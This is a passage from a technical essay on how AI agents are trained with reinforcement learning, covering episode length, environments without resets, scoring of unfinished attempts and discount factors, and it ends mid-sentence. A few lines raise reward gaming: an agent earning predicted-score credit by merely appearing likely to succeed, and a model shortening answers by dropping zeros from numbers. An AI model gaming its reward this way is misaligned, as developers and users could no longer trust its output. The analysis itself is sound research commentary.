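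Task length and episode length are easily confused in claims about Z.ai's other models. The company's GitHub page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, credits GLM-5.1 with sustaining its progress over hundreds of rounds and thousands of tool calls, but this describes the finished model at work, not its training. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reported that some of the next model's training exercises had taken "days to complete". These are more likely to be an expert's working days than the agent's running time, because Z.ai, as quoted by Constellation Research, describes the tasks as resembling "real units of expert work". If so, the days measure task length, and an agent might finish such an exercise in a few hours. The report would then not show that Z.ai's episodes are many times longer than Alibaba's.

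GLM-5.3 is still useful evidence for premise 2. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to later training, according to the model card, *GLM-5.3*. That training used a larger and more varied set of environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai also trained the model on attempts one at a time, without waiting for a whole batch, and split long records into compacted segments. Both techniques make long episodes easier to use. For example, when a developer doesn't have to wait for the slowest of 16 attempts, an attempt that runs for hours delays training less.

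### OpenAI, Anthropic and the limits of disclosure

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 as its first model trained natively to work across several context windows through compaction. At least some of its training episodes were therefore probably longer than a single window, but we can't tell from this how much longer. Alibaba's records of Anthropic's Claude Code show that it also compacts its history, but Anthropic could have added this product feature without training Claude on long chains of summaries.

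Both companies generally keep their training details private, including the number of turns, the time limits and how they turn a score into an update. So the most precise public figures come from developers with a reason to share them. Alibaba was presenting an engineering system, and Cursor was explaining a model it had built on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model.

This skews the evidence in two directions. Engineers who have built a system for very long runs will demonstrate it on very long runs, which is why Wang and colleagues chose repository building. Their 1.93 hours is probably well above the average for agent training, even at Alibaba. But the closed developers have the strongest agents and a great deal of computing power, so their longest episodes may exceed any published figure. The published figures show that training episodes of several hours exist, but not how common they are.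 METR has estimated a growth rate for task length, but a similar estimate for episode length would be guesswork.

### Many tasks without a reset

Each episode described so far covers a single task, and the next attempt starts in a clean copy of the environment. But people use agents in environments that persist. A personal assistant that handles someone's email on Tuesday, for example, still has the files, notes and mistakes from Monday. Some researchers have therefore begun training agents on sequences of tasks with no reset in between, which makes the episode longer without lengthening any one task.

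Romain Froger and colleagues turned two existing benchmarks into sequences of tasks in *No Reset: Evaluating and Training Persistent Agents on Task Sequences* (2026), which Voss (2026) summarises in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*. GAIA2 places an assistant in a simulated world of everyday applications such as email, calendars and shopping, and SWE-Bench Pro is a collection of 731 complex coding tasks. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a small agent model, describes both benchmarks in their original form, with separate tasks.

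In the new version, conversation history, memory, files and the results of earlier actions carry over from one task to the next. Agents that did well on isolated tasks became noticeably less reliable as this material built up. Froger and colleagues then trained agents on whole sequences of tasks, a method they call Seq-RL. These agents were more reliable in continuous sessions, and the improvement carried over to kinds of tasks they had not trained on. Voss gives no figures for either effect, so it is hard to judge how much the method would matter in practice.

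*CRONOS* (2026) is a simulated benchmark in which a robot performs four tasks in a row in the same scene. The paper compares training robot-control models with a reset after each short episode to training them with stretches four times as long between resets. Results on the first task were similar. On the second, OpenVLA succeeded 40% of the time when trained with the longer stretches and 26% with the shorter ones, while SpatialVLA succeeded 33% and 18% of the time. On the fourth, training with longer stretches nearly doubled OpenVLA's success rate and tripled SpatialVLA's.

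The pattern makes sense, because a robot that always starts from a tidy table never learns to cope with the mess left by its previous task. But simply fine-tuning the models without resets failed. *CRONOS* got the approach to work only by rationing resets carefully and correcting biases in the original models.

Whether language-model agents benefit from keeping all their earlier work is less clear. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compares agents that keep their history between research tasks with agents that start afresh. All five agents made faster progress with their history, mainly because they reached a first valid solution sooner, but their final results were not consistently better. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis sessions, finds that resetting the environment partway through helps agents whose earlier work was poor and hurts those whose earlier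 work was good. As a session went on, agents also took fewer steps per request and relied on what they had already built, which can leave an early error undiscovered.

None of these agents had trained on sequences of tasks, so the results also support training on them. An agent has to learn which parts of its past to trust, and it has no incentive to learn this if every training task starts without any history from earlier tasks.

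### When later tasks reward earlier actions

How far reward extends across a sequence of tasks depends largely on whether the tasks share a reward or only an environment. Yanxi Chen and colleagues (2026), in work from Alibaba, train on long episodes that alternate between solving a task and updating a set of notes about the environment. Training runs end to end across the sequence, so a note the agent writes after the first task can earn credit from success on a later one.

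*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes training agents to operate phones without fully resetting the phone between most episodes. A full reset takes several minutes, so the system usually just returns to the home screen, and changes to files or the clipboard can remain for the next episode. If training scores each episode separately, as is usual, an action that leaves behind a useful file gets no credit when a later episode benefits from it.

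Ordinary training doesn't reward behaviour such as setting up the extra account in the repository example. In the phone system, the account might survive and prove useful, but the agent would have no direct reason to create it because each task is scored separately. If the tasks in a sequence shared a reward, the account could help with the fifth task, and training would then reinforce the decision to create it during the first.

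If changes left over from earlier episodes accumulate for long enough, some tasks also become trivial because the work is already done. The phone system therefore still does a full reset from time to time.

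## Why episodes are still cut short

Even episodes of several hours are short compared with some of the jobs developers want agents to do. An agent can need more than 12 hours to reproduce a research paper, for example, but the researchers who trained one to do this stopped each attempt after six hours at most. Episodes are cut short mainly because of cost. Some results also suggest that an agent can learn long tasks without long episodes, which would remove much of the support for premise 2.

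### The cost of a 20-hour episode

Suppose a developer uses 512 episodes for each update, as Alibaba does. If each episode lasts two hours, and the developer runs all 512 at once and waits for them to finish, it can make 12 updates a day, or 360 in 30 days, ignoring the time each update takes to compute. If each episode lasts 20 hours, the developer can make only 36 updates in 30 days.

That may be too few updates. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training small coding agents at the data company Snowflake. The best model trained on unmodified public tasks came after 340 updates. That many would take about four weeks at one update every two hours, and more than nine months at one every 20 hours.

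The developer can avoid the wait by updating the model while agents are still working. The drawback is that the model then trains on stale data. Staleness is the number of updates the model has had since it produced the data.

| | Agents running at once | Episodes per update | Updates in 30 days | Updates during one episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-hour episodes, waiting for all to finish | 512 | 512 | 360 | 0 |
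| 20-hour episodes, waiting for all to finish | 512 | 512 | 36 | 0 |
| 20-hour episodes, ten times the machines, no waiting | 5,120 | 512 | 360 | 10 |
| 20-hour episodes, smaller updates, no waiting | 512 | 51 | 360 | 10 |

Stale data is a problem because an update should correct what the model does now, and an older version of the model may have made choices that the current one would rarely make. Arctic-SWE partly corrects for this by weighting each token by the current model's probability of producing it divided by the older model's, capped at 2. It also discards any attempt more than four or eight updates old, depending on the run. All the episodes in the last two rows would exceed both age limits if counted from their first turn.

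Snowflake had trouble with stale attempts even though it stops them at 100 turns. In one run, a single server had 186 requests to process while the others had eight. The slow attempts held up the rest of their groups, and the system discarded 27 attempts per update. When Snowflake began sending new work to the least busy server, the system discarded fewer than one attempt per update, and the time per update fell from 22 minutes to 11.6.

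Other methods reduce the idle time that slow episodes cause. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to solve mathematics problems with tools, limits how many tokens and tool calls an attempt can use in one round of training and resumes unfinished attempts in later rounds. This made training 2.2 to 2.5 times faster, although an older version of the model may have written the start of a resumed attempt. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) runs more agents at once on slow types of task, so that these don't delay an update that also includes quick ones. Even with such methods, a 20-hour episode still occupies an agent for 20 hours.

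How much those hours cost depends on what the agent is doing. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 tasks. The agents spent between 48% and 76% of each run waiting for the model to produce its next step, which requires expensive processors. An agent that spends most of a day waiting for an experiment to finish would use the model for much less of that time.

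Stronger models may also need less time. GPT-6 Astra solved 36 tasks, 34 of them within the first hour, so a one-hour limit would have made little difference to it. Across all the models, however, 42% of solutions came after the first hour and 21% after the second.

### KLong's rising time limit

*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to reproduce machine-learning papers. The agent reads a paper, then writes and runs code for the experiments without access to the original code. A separate model scores the work against detailed criteria. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, and *KLong* describes end-to-end reinforcement learning on attempts of that length as infeasible.

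They began with imitation instead, training their own 106-billion-parameter model to predict the actions in thousands of long attempts by Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The attempts were too long for the model's context window, so they split each one into overlapping pieces and started every piece with the task description and the reading of the paper. On PaperBench, a benchmark of 20 papers to reproduce, the average score rose from 38.63 to 55.92. The average attempt grew from 115 turns to 733, and from 1.5 hours to 8.9.

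Reinforcement learning came next, with a time limit that rose in stages. The score reached 57.29 with a two-hour limit, 58.65 with four hours and 62.59 with six. Altogether, reinforcement learning added 6.67 points, about two-fifths of the gain from imitation.

More than half of those 6.67 points came with the six-hour limit, which fits the idea that models learn something from long episodes that they don't learn from shorter ones. But if each stage continued from the one before, as described in the method, the model had also had more training by then, and the scores don't show whether the gain came from that or from the longer episodes.

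*KLong* supports premise 2 in one respect, because the time limit tripled during training. But even the longest episodes were half the maximum length of a full task. They were also shorter than the 8.9 hours that the model already worked on average after imitation learning.

The time limit also made most attempts end at the same moment, so the scoring model suddenly had a long queue and the machines that ran the agents stood idle. Liu, Ma and colleagues now use those machines to start attempts for the next round, and carry over any that are unfinished.

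### Scoring an unfinished attempt

When an attempt hits the limit, the developer has to decide how much reward to give the incomplete work, and that choice affects whether the agent learns to do groundwork. Suppose an agent has 200 turns to build a repository of nine packages, and training compares two attempts.

In attempt A, the agent spends its first 100 turns on shared code that will make every package quick to write. It has finished two packages by turn 200 and would have finished all nine by turn 280. In attempt B, the agent starts on the packages immediately and has finished five by turn 200, but its code is so tangled that the agent would never have finished the rest.

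| Score at the cutoff | Attempt A | Attempt B | Attempt that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for unfinished work | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Partial credit | 2/9 | 5/9 | B |
| A critic's estimate of the final score | 0.8, say | 0.1, say | A |

Arctic-SWE uses the first method. An agent that reaches the limit of 100 turns or 131,072 tokens without fixing the bug gets zero, the same as one that submits a wrong fix. In the main runs, a malformed command gets −1. Liu, Wang and colleagues reason that an agent that runs out of turns has made a real attempt, and that a heavier penalty would discourage exploration.

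If both score zero, B ranks no higher than A, and both rank below any attempt that finishes in time. Training therefore reinforces groundwork only if it leads to a reward before the cutoff. If every attempt in a group runs out of time, they all score zero, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues point out that a method like GRPO gets no signal from such a group.

Partial credit, which both Alibaba and *KLong* use, avoids that problem. On 30 tasks in which an agent has to reproduce an existing program's behaviour from examples, Li and colleagues found an average score of 0.221 with pass-or-fail scoring and 0.653 with credit for partial progress. But for attempt A, partial credit is worse than zero, because it teaches the agent to prefer B.

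Only the critic's estimate can reward A for work that produces results after the cutoff. *rl-triton* (2026), a code library for calculating advantages, supports this approach. But if every training attempt stops at turn 200, the critic is never trained on how an attempt like A turns out, and it may undervalue A because so few of A's packages work yet. Letting some attempts run longer would help. However, Alibaba, *KLong* and Arctic-SWE all use group-relative methods, which have no critic.

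Some developers leave unfinished attempts out of the update, which can stall training or make it collapse. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a run in which many good attempts were long enough to hit the limit. Leaving them out removed most of the data, and the reward stopped rising. Raising the limit fixed the problem. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that an earlier project, DeepSWE, found training more stable without unfinished attempts, but that the same approach made *SWE-Master*'s own training collapse.

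As a compromise, *ScienceIDE* (2026) includes unfinished attempts in the group average used as the baseline for the other attempts, but excludes the unfinished attempts' tokens from the update, so Attempt A's groundwork still gets no credit.

Attempts can also hit the limit because the agent doesn't stop when the work is done. *SWE-MILE* (2026) lowers the reward for these attempts, and lowers it more the earlier the code was good enough to pass. If that happened at turn 80 of 200, the reward would be 0.4 instead of 1. This teaches the agent to finish promptly and gives it no reason to keep improving code that already passes.

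### Predicting how an attempt will end

Developers may not need to run an attempt to the end if they can predict its final score from the first part. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents that fix software bugs. They stopped every training attempt at 40 turns and never ran the final tests.

Before training, a strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared earlier attempts at each task that had done well in the tests with ones that had done badly. It used the comparison to write a scoring guide for each task, with criteria such as whether the agent had found the relevant code or checked its changes. During training, a cheaper model used the guide to score unfinished attempts against one another in groups of eight.

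The comparison used Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, and measured how many bugs it could fix when allowed to work to the end:

| Training method | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| No further training | 44.5% |
| Full attempts, real test results | 49.7% |
| Full attempts, real test results, but updating only on the first 40 turns | 49.8% |
| Attempts stopped at 40 turns, predicted score | 51.6% |

The last method used 52.7% fewer tokens during training than the full attempts. Its lead of 1.9 points is small, and the margins of error (about one point either way) don't include variation between training runs, so the safer conclusion is that stopping early did no harm.

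One likely reason is that the early turns matter most. Yao and colleagues found that the model's choice of next step was less certain in the first 40 turns than in the following 40, when its earlier decisions had narrowed its options. The scoring guides also distinguished between attempts with the same test result. With real results, 34.3% of groups had no differences to learn from, while the scoring model using the guides left only 9.9% unranked.

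The scoring guide predicted test results poorly. When two attempts had different results, it ranked the better one higher 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It may have worked by rewarding good habits, such as checking each change, whether or not the attempt would have passed.

The experiment was also an easy test of the method. Full attempts averaged about 60 turns, so the cutoff removed only about a third of the work, and each training run used just 250 tasks. The guides also depended on earlier attempts that had run to the end, so for a 20-hour task, a developer would still have to run some attempts in full before it could cut others short.

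*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) stops an attempt only when a predictor is confident about the result, then uses the predicted result as the reward. On simulated customer-service tasks, ordinary GRPO training raised a small model's success rate from 20.8% to 35.0%. With early stopping, the most cautious setting saved 10.1% of the computing and did about as well as full training, at 35.6%. Another setting saved 47.3% and reached 31.9%, or 78% of the gain from full training. A more aggressive one saved 63.0% but kept only 53% of the gain.

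In both experiments, researchers deliberately shortened episodes, but they used small models, so the results provide little evidence of how common this is at the leading companies. Training can still reward consequences that would come after a shortened episode ends. If the scorer gives a high mark at turn 40 because it predicts that the tests will pass at turn 60, the agent gets credit for that later success even though the episode has ended. But because the credit depends on a prediction, an agent could also earn it by only appearing likely to succeed.

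### Learning long tasks without long episodes

A broader objection to premise 2 is that agents may not need to practise long tasks at all. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describes this view as AI companies' big research bet. The bet is that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of different environments, will learn general problem-solving skills, including the ability to make progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. If this is right, demand for agents that can do long tasks could keep growing while episodes stay at a few hours.

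Supporters can point out that models have become able to work for longer as companies have done more of this training. They also expect models to learn more within a single session. An employee may need six months of experience to become useful, and a model might be able to hold that much in a large enough context window, without any change to its weights.

Patel is doubtful, arguing that reinforcement learning works best when a developer can run many copies of an agent on the same task under the same conditions. A developer can copy a software repository a thousand times, but not a court case, an election or a new business. The results of such tasks may also take months or years to arrive, and the developer can't replay events to find out which action made the difference. Transfer from shorter tasks would be most valuable for tasks like these, but it is also hardest to test on them.

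Patel also cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model trained at a short context length may perform worse when used at a long one. Patel takes this as a hint that short training doesn't fully carry over to long tasks, but he says he may be reading too much into it. Amodei was talking about the amount of text a model processes at once, which compaction can keep small even on a long task, so his remark doesn't settle the question about long tasks.

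The bug-fixing experiment modestly supports the companies' bet, since updating on only the first 40 turns worked as well as updating on whole attempts. But going from 40 turns to 60 is a much smaller step than going from hours to weeks.

Imitation is another way to avoid long episodes. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, used no reinforcement learning. They built 1,535 tasks for agents that work at a command line and had an independent agent attempt them during construction. If the supplied materials included work that was already done, they rebuilt the task so the agent had to do that work itself. They then added requirements that depended on earlier results.

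Zou, Ma and colleagues kept 2,852 attempts by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for Qwen3.5-27B to imitate. These attempts averaged 52.8 turns, compared with averages of 4 to 16 turns in the nine other collections they examined. After this training, Qwen3.5-27B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 41.6% to 55.8%. Another model with the same starting point had reached 52.8% after imitating about 32,000 attempts from a different collection.

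The resulting model, TerminalHorizon-27B, also worked for longer. In one case study, both it and the original model had 12 hours to combine three-dimensional scans taken from several viewpoints. The original stopped after 12.1 minutes because it had done well on a measure of its own design, which compared the result with a single view. TerminalHorizon-27B checked how well its method predicted views it had left out, found gaps and revised the method. Its final score was 27% higher. This single example suggests that a model can learn persistence from attempts much shorter than the task it later faces.

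Training on longer examples doesn't always help. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) varied how much of each example a model imitated. A model trained on the first 12,000 tokens solved 29 tasks on average, while one trained on the first 16,000 solved 26. Agents trained on very short excerpts learned to give up too early, and those trained on long ones learned to continue when they should have stopped.

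*T1* (2026) also provides evidence that imitation isn't enough. It reports a command-line agent's scores before any training on these tasks, after imitation, and after reinforcement learning. On Terminal-Bench Hard, the scores were 20.0%, 28.3% and 38.0%. On Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, which gives partial credit, they were 18.9, 23.6 and 27.9. On both benchmarks, reinforcement learning added about as much as imitation had. These results don't establish that the episodes had to be long, because *T1* also changed the reward and the training tasks.

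Imitation requires a teacher model that can already do the task. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 69.75 on PaperBench, and *KLong*'s model still scored seven points lower after both imitation and reinforcement learning. A company with the strongest model has no better one to imitate, so it has more reason to pay for long episodes than the academic teams that publish most of these experiments.

A student can also copy habits that its teacher acquired in long episodes. If reinforcement learning taught the teacher to prepare early for a distant reward, the student could learn to do the same from written examples, even if none of the student's own training episodes lasted more than a few minutes.

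## The discount factor and the penalties that can replace it

A 300-turn episode rewards behaviour over all 300 turns only if the final score still counts at the first turn. With a discount factor γ well below 1, it would hardly count. Premise 3 is that developers don't discount late rewards in this way. This is mostly true for language-model agents, but developers carried the practice over from models that wrote a single short reply, so it isn't a recent change.

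### Why game-playing systems discounted

Researchers developed reinforcement learning largely on games and robot control, where rewards can arrive at any point in a very long episode. A discount keeps the sum of those rewards finite and makes estimates of that sum less noisy.

Discounting can greatly reduce noise. Suppose a game lasts 20,000 steps, and each step adds an independent random reward with a variance of 1. The undiscounted sum has a variance of 20,000. With γ at 0.998, the variance is about 250, because rewards more than about a thousand steps away hardly count.

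Discounting can also compensate for limited data. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) studied methods that train a critic partly on its own predictions for later states. For several of these methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a regularization term, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting noise in a small dataset. How much this helps depends on the amount of data and its other properties.

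### OpenAI Five's lengthening horizon

OpenAI moved γ towards 1 when training OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that played the video game Dota 2. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 moves per player. OpenAI (2018) rewarded the networks mostly for things that human players track during a game, such as kills and wealth. These rewards come at different times, so γ affects which of them the networks pursue. For example, winning control of the map often means giving up gold in the short term.

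During one Dota 2 training run, OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997. It described this as lengthening a reward's half-life, the delay at which the reward loses half its weight, from 46 seconds to five minutes. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second and the networks acted on every fourth frame, so one step took 0.133 seconds. The half-life is therefore 346 steps, or 46 seconds, at γ = 0.998 and 2,310 steps, or just over five minutes, at γ = 0.9997.

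OpenAI later lengthened the horizon further. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that it rose from 60 to 840 seconds over the whole project. These are effective horizons, calculated as 1/(1 − γ) steps and converted to seconds. An effective horizon is about 1.4 times the half-life, so these numbers can't be compared directly with the half-life figures. A companion paper, *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), gives the final γ as 1 − 1/6300, which corresponds to exactly 840 seconds.

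| γ | Half-life | Effective horizon | Weight of a win 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 46 seconds | 67 seconds | Practically zero |
| 0.9997 | 5.1 minutes | 7.4 minutes | 0.2% |
| 0.99984 | 9.7 minutes | 14 minutes | 4% |

Even the last setting left a win with only 4% of its weight at the first move.

When OpenAI took an agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued its training with longer ones, the agent won more often, up to the longest horizons tested (6 to 12 minutes), although the gains got smaller. But OpenAI also trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with a horizon that never went above 360 seconds, and it won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Rerun had other advantages, such as game rules that didn't change during training, but its win rate shows that the 840-second horizon wasn't necessary for that level of play.

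### An inherited default

Discounting is much less useful in language-model training. If replies of the same length each earn a single reward at the end, discounting shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor, so it doesn't make the estimate steadier. The sum of rewards is finite even without discounting, and a group-relative method has no critic for discounting to regularize.

When the only reward comes at the end of an episode, shortening the horizon would gain a developer nothing and would do harm, because the earliest actions would get no credit. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes how OpenAI trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. People compared pairs of summaries, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its score for a finished summary became the reward. If OpenAI had credited each token only with the reward arriving at that step, the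 last token would have received all the credit, and training would have left the rest of the summary as it was. A horizon 20 tokens shorter than the summary would have left the first 20 tokens without credit.

Developers of language models set γ to 1 from early on. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used γ = 1 three months before the company's Dota 2 paper, which used 0.99984. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes the forerunner of ChatGPT, applied no discount either. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) calls γ = 1 the natural choice for an episode of finite length. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, nearly all frameworks for training language models used γ = 1 by 2026, and researchers rarely tried other values.

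There is no recent trend of developers removing the discount, but the episodes they train without one have become much longer. With γ set to 1 in both cases, OpenAI capped replies at 1,000 tokens in its 2022 work, whereas Alibaba's repository-building episodes ran to about 700,000.

The usual justification for not discounting has also changed. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that γ = 1 is common because episodes are short, but agents' episodes no longer are. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) gives the reason that training without a discount doesn't penalize long outputs relative to short ones. This reason has become stronger as episodes have grown.

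### What a discount would do to a long run

Suppose that the model wrote 100,000 of the tokens in the repository agent's 300 turns and that its tools output the rest.

| One step is | γ | Delay | Share of the final reward left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A turn | 0.999 | 300 turns | 74% |
| A turn | 0.99 | 300 turns | 5% |
| A turn | 0.95 | 300 turns | 0.00002% |
| A token | 0.99999 | 100,000 tokens | 37% |
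| A token | 0.9999 | 100,000 tokens | 0.005% |

When messages are hundreds of tokens long, a discount factor γ of 0.9999 per token removes far more of the reward than 0.99 per message. *ArCHer* (2024), which trains agents at the level of both messages and tokens, matches a discount of γ per message with one of γ^(1/L) per token, where L is the number of tokens in a message. For a 333-token message, 0.99 per message corresponds to about 0.99997 per token.

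To give the first turn half of the final reward, a developer would need a γ of about 0.9977 per turn or 0.999993 per token. If the episode became ten times as long, 1 − γ would have to shrink tenfold. If γ stayed fixed, the opening turns would get less of the final reward as episodes grew longer.

Discounting also changes how much each task counts in training. With γ at 0.99 per turn, a success at the end of a 30-turn task counts for 74% of its value at the start of the task, compared with 5% for a 300-turn task. Unless the algorithm rescales the returns for each task, the model learns more from succeeding at a short task than a long one, so adding long tasks has less effect than the developer probably intended.

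### What recent recipes use

Most agent recipes with published details, including Composer 2, Alibaba's QwenGyre, *KLong* and Arctic-SWE, use a group-relative method and so don't discount. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines a group-relative method with separate credit for each turn, which requires a discount factor. It uses 1, chosen after testing 0.95.

Other recipes keep γ in their equations. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), on a family of models from the Chinese developer MiniMax, defines the return with γ multiplying later rewards. *CompactionRL* (2026), tested on Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, and *Occamy-1.0* (2026), on an open 35-billion-parameter model, both use PPO, an algorithm that usually relies on a critic.

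In the table below, "1 in effect" means every turn receives the same final score, and a dash means the table gives no value.

| Recipe | Algorithm | γ | λ | Length or time penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2, in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* | Group-relative | 1 in effect | Not used | Nonlinear penalty on tokens, tool calls and turns |
| QwenGyre (Qwen 3.6 and 3.8) | GSPO, group-relative | 1 in effect | Not used | None, but a time limit with partial credit |
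| *KLong* | Group-relative | 1 in effect | Not used | Time limit, raised from two to six hours |
| Arctic-SWE | Group-relative | 1 in effect | Not used | Limit of 100 turns, with zero for unfinished work |
| *ProCredit* (Qwen3.5) | Group-relative, with credit per turn | 1 | Not used | None |
| *The MiniMax-M2 Series* | Return from each turn onward, minus a baseline | In the formula, value — | — | Reward for finishing quickly |
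| *CompactionRL* (GLM-4.5-Air) | PPO with a critic | — | — | — |
| *Occamy-1.0* | PPO with a critic | — | 1.0 for the critic | — |

Premise 3 therefore holds for the recipes whose γ can be established, though mostly as a by-product of the algorithm. It could stop holding if developers switch from a group-relative method to one with a critic, because they would have to choose γ again and may choose a value below 1 to stabilize the critic. Even when γ is 1, a recipe with λ below 1 relies on an accurate critic to credit early turns.

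### Experiments that put the discount back

Some researchers have reintroduced a discount on purpose, with very different results depending on the task.

Liu and colleagues tested discounting in *GEM* with a guessing game. The agent must find a hidden number between 1 and 50, and after each guess it learns whether the number is higher or lower. The best strategy is to halve the range each time, which finds any number within six guesses. At γ = 1, an agent that guesses inefficiently earns as much as one that halves the range, provided it finds the number before the turn limit. When the researchers trained a small Qwen model with lower values of γ, the number of turns it used fell towards the optimum.

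Liu and colleagues point out that developers who use GRPO, and so can't discount, have instead adjusted the maximum number of turns to get efficient behaviour. A turn limit can therefore partly replace a discount, but its effect is much more abrupt. With a 20-turn limit, for example, success earns the same reward at turn 3 as at turn 19, and nothing at turn 21.

In the guessing game, the fastest way to succeed is also the most reliable. Ma and colleagues found that a discount was harmful when the fastest way was not the most reliable. They trained models on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications where an agent might have to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off all the others. Programs check the result, such as whether the alarm is set to the requested time. The researchers ran these checks after every turn and rewarded any increase in the share that passed, in addition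 to the reward for completing the task.

| Model size | GRPO | *ProCredit*, γ = 0.95 | *ProCredit*, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 66.3% | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9 billion | 72.8% | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion | 75.0% | 65.1% | 78.7% |

The figures are the share of test tasks completed, averaged over three training runs. With the discount, the two larger models did worse than under plain GRPO, even though they received more detailed feedback. The three-point gap between the discounted and undiscounted versions of the smallest model could be chance, since runs varied by about as much. The larger models' gaps of 10 and 13 points are less likely to be chance. The same pattern appeared in GiGPO, an earlier method with a default γ of 0.95, where removing the discount raised the largest model's score from 57.0% to 74.4%.

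Ma and colleagues describe the discount as a "length tax". With a discount factor γ of 0.95, turn 5 of a successful 10-turn attempt receives 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the reward for completion, while turn 5 of a successful 30-turn attempt receives 0.95²⁵, or 28%. When every attempt in a group succeeds, the shortest one almost always gets the most credit, so the model learns to use fewer turns. At this setting, attempts by the two smaller models were 9% and 20% shorter than under GRPO. Performance fell mainly on medium and hard tasks, which needed the turns that the models had cut.

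The experiment doesn't rule out a milder discount. A γ of 0.95 has an effective horizon of 20 turns, which is short for tasks that can take dozens of operations. At 0.999, turn 5 of the 30-turn attempt would still receive 98% of the reward.

Other work uses separate discounts for turns and tokens. If the same γ applies to every token, a turn with a long explanation discounts later rewards more than a turn with a brief command. At 0.999 per token, 500 tokens remove 39% of a later reward and 50 tokens remove 5%, although each might be a single decision. *Verlog*, a training framework for long tasks, avoids this by discounting turns and tokens separately, and did better with separate discounts than without them. It has trained agents on episodes of more than 400 turns. *VAGEN* (2025), for agents that work with images, first estimates the advantage of a whole turn, then adds it at the turn's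 last token and passes it back through the earlier tokens with a separate token-level γ.

*VETTA* (2026) uses a separate γ and λ for turns and for tokens. The turn-level estimate sets how much credit a response receives overall, and the token-level estimate adjusts how that credit varies across its tokens. All of these methods let a developer discount turns but not tokens, or the reverse.

Two methods use a discounted return to lengthen the span of reward, where the alternative would be to score each turn on its own. *MaxIM* (2026), which is designed to reward foresight, trains a model to keep a running summary of an agent's work and scores the summary at each turn. If the model drops an important fact early on, it can't get it back, so training uses a discounted return to pass later rewards back to earlier turns. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy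 Optimization* (2025), which trains models to solve problems with tools, also passes rewards back this way.

As in Dota 2, rewards in these methods can arrive before the end of an episode. As developers add scores for intermediate progress, the choice of γ matters again, and some will probably set it below 1.

### When a length penalty acts like a discount

Developers who leave γ at 1 still have reason to want quick agents, since tokens cost money and users dislike waiting. Many therefore subtract a length penalty from the reward. If this penalty worked the same way as a discount, premise 3 would be formally true but would make no practical difference.

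For short outputs, the two are nearly the same. A correct answer that takes K steps is worth γᴷ under a discount, and when K is small compared with the effective horizon,

γᴷ ≈ 1 − (1 − γ)K

When the total discount is small, discounting a final reward of 1 by γ per step is approximately the same as subtracting a fixed penalty of 1 − γ per step. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) used this connection in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* to shorten answers to mathematics problems. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each token of reasoning, then trained with GRPO. On a set of school mathematics problems, one Qwen model's average response fell from 218 tokens to 170, with accuracy unchanged at 91%.

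They also proved that if γ is close enough to 1, the best policy under the discount maximizes the chance of success first, and only then minimizes length. How close depends on the task. Suppose the repository agent can take a shortcut that works 90% of the time in 100 turns, or a careful route that always works in 200. A discount favours the careful route only if γ is above about 0.9989. At 0.99, the shortcut's expected discounted reward is 0.33 and the careful route's is 0.13. Ayoub and colleagues looked for the strongest discount that didn't lower accuracy in training, so their results show only that a harmless setting exists. When they discounted the whole response instead of only the reasoning, the model sometimes shortened the answer itself, for example by dropping zeros from large numbers.

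A per-token penalty stops resembling a discount over long runs. At 0.0001 per token, the penalty for a 600,000-token attempt would be 60 times the reward for passing the tests, while a discount can remove at most the whole reward.

Cursor uses a curve that gets flatter as attempts get longer. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* defines the penalty as:

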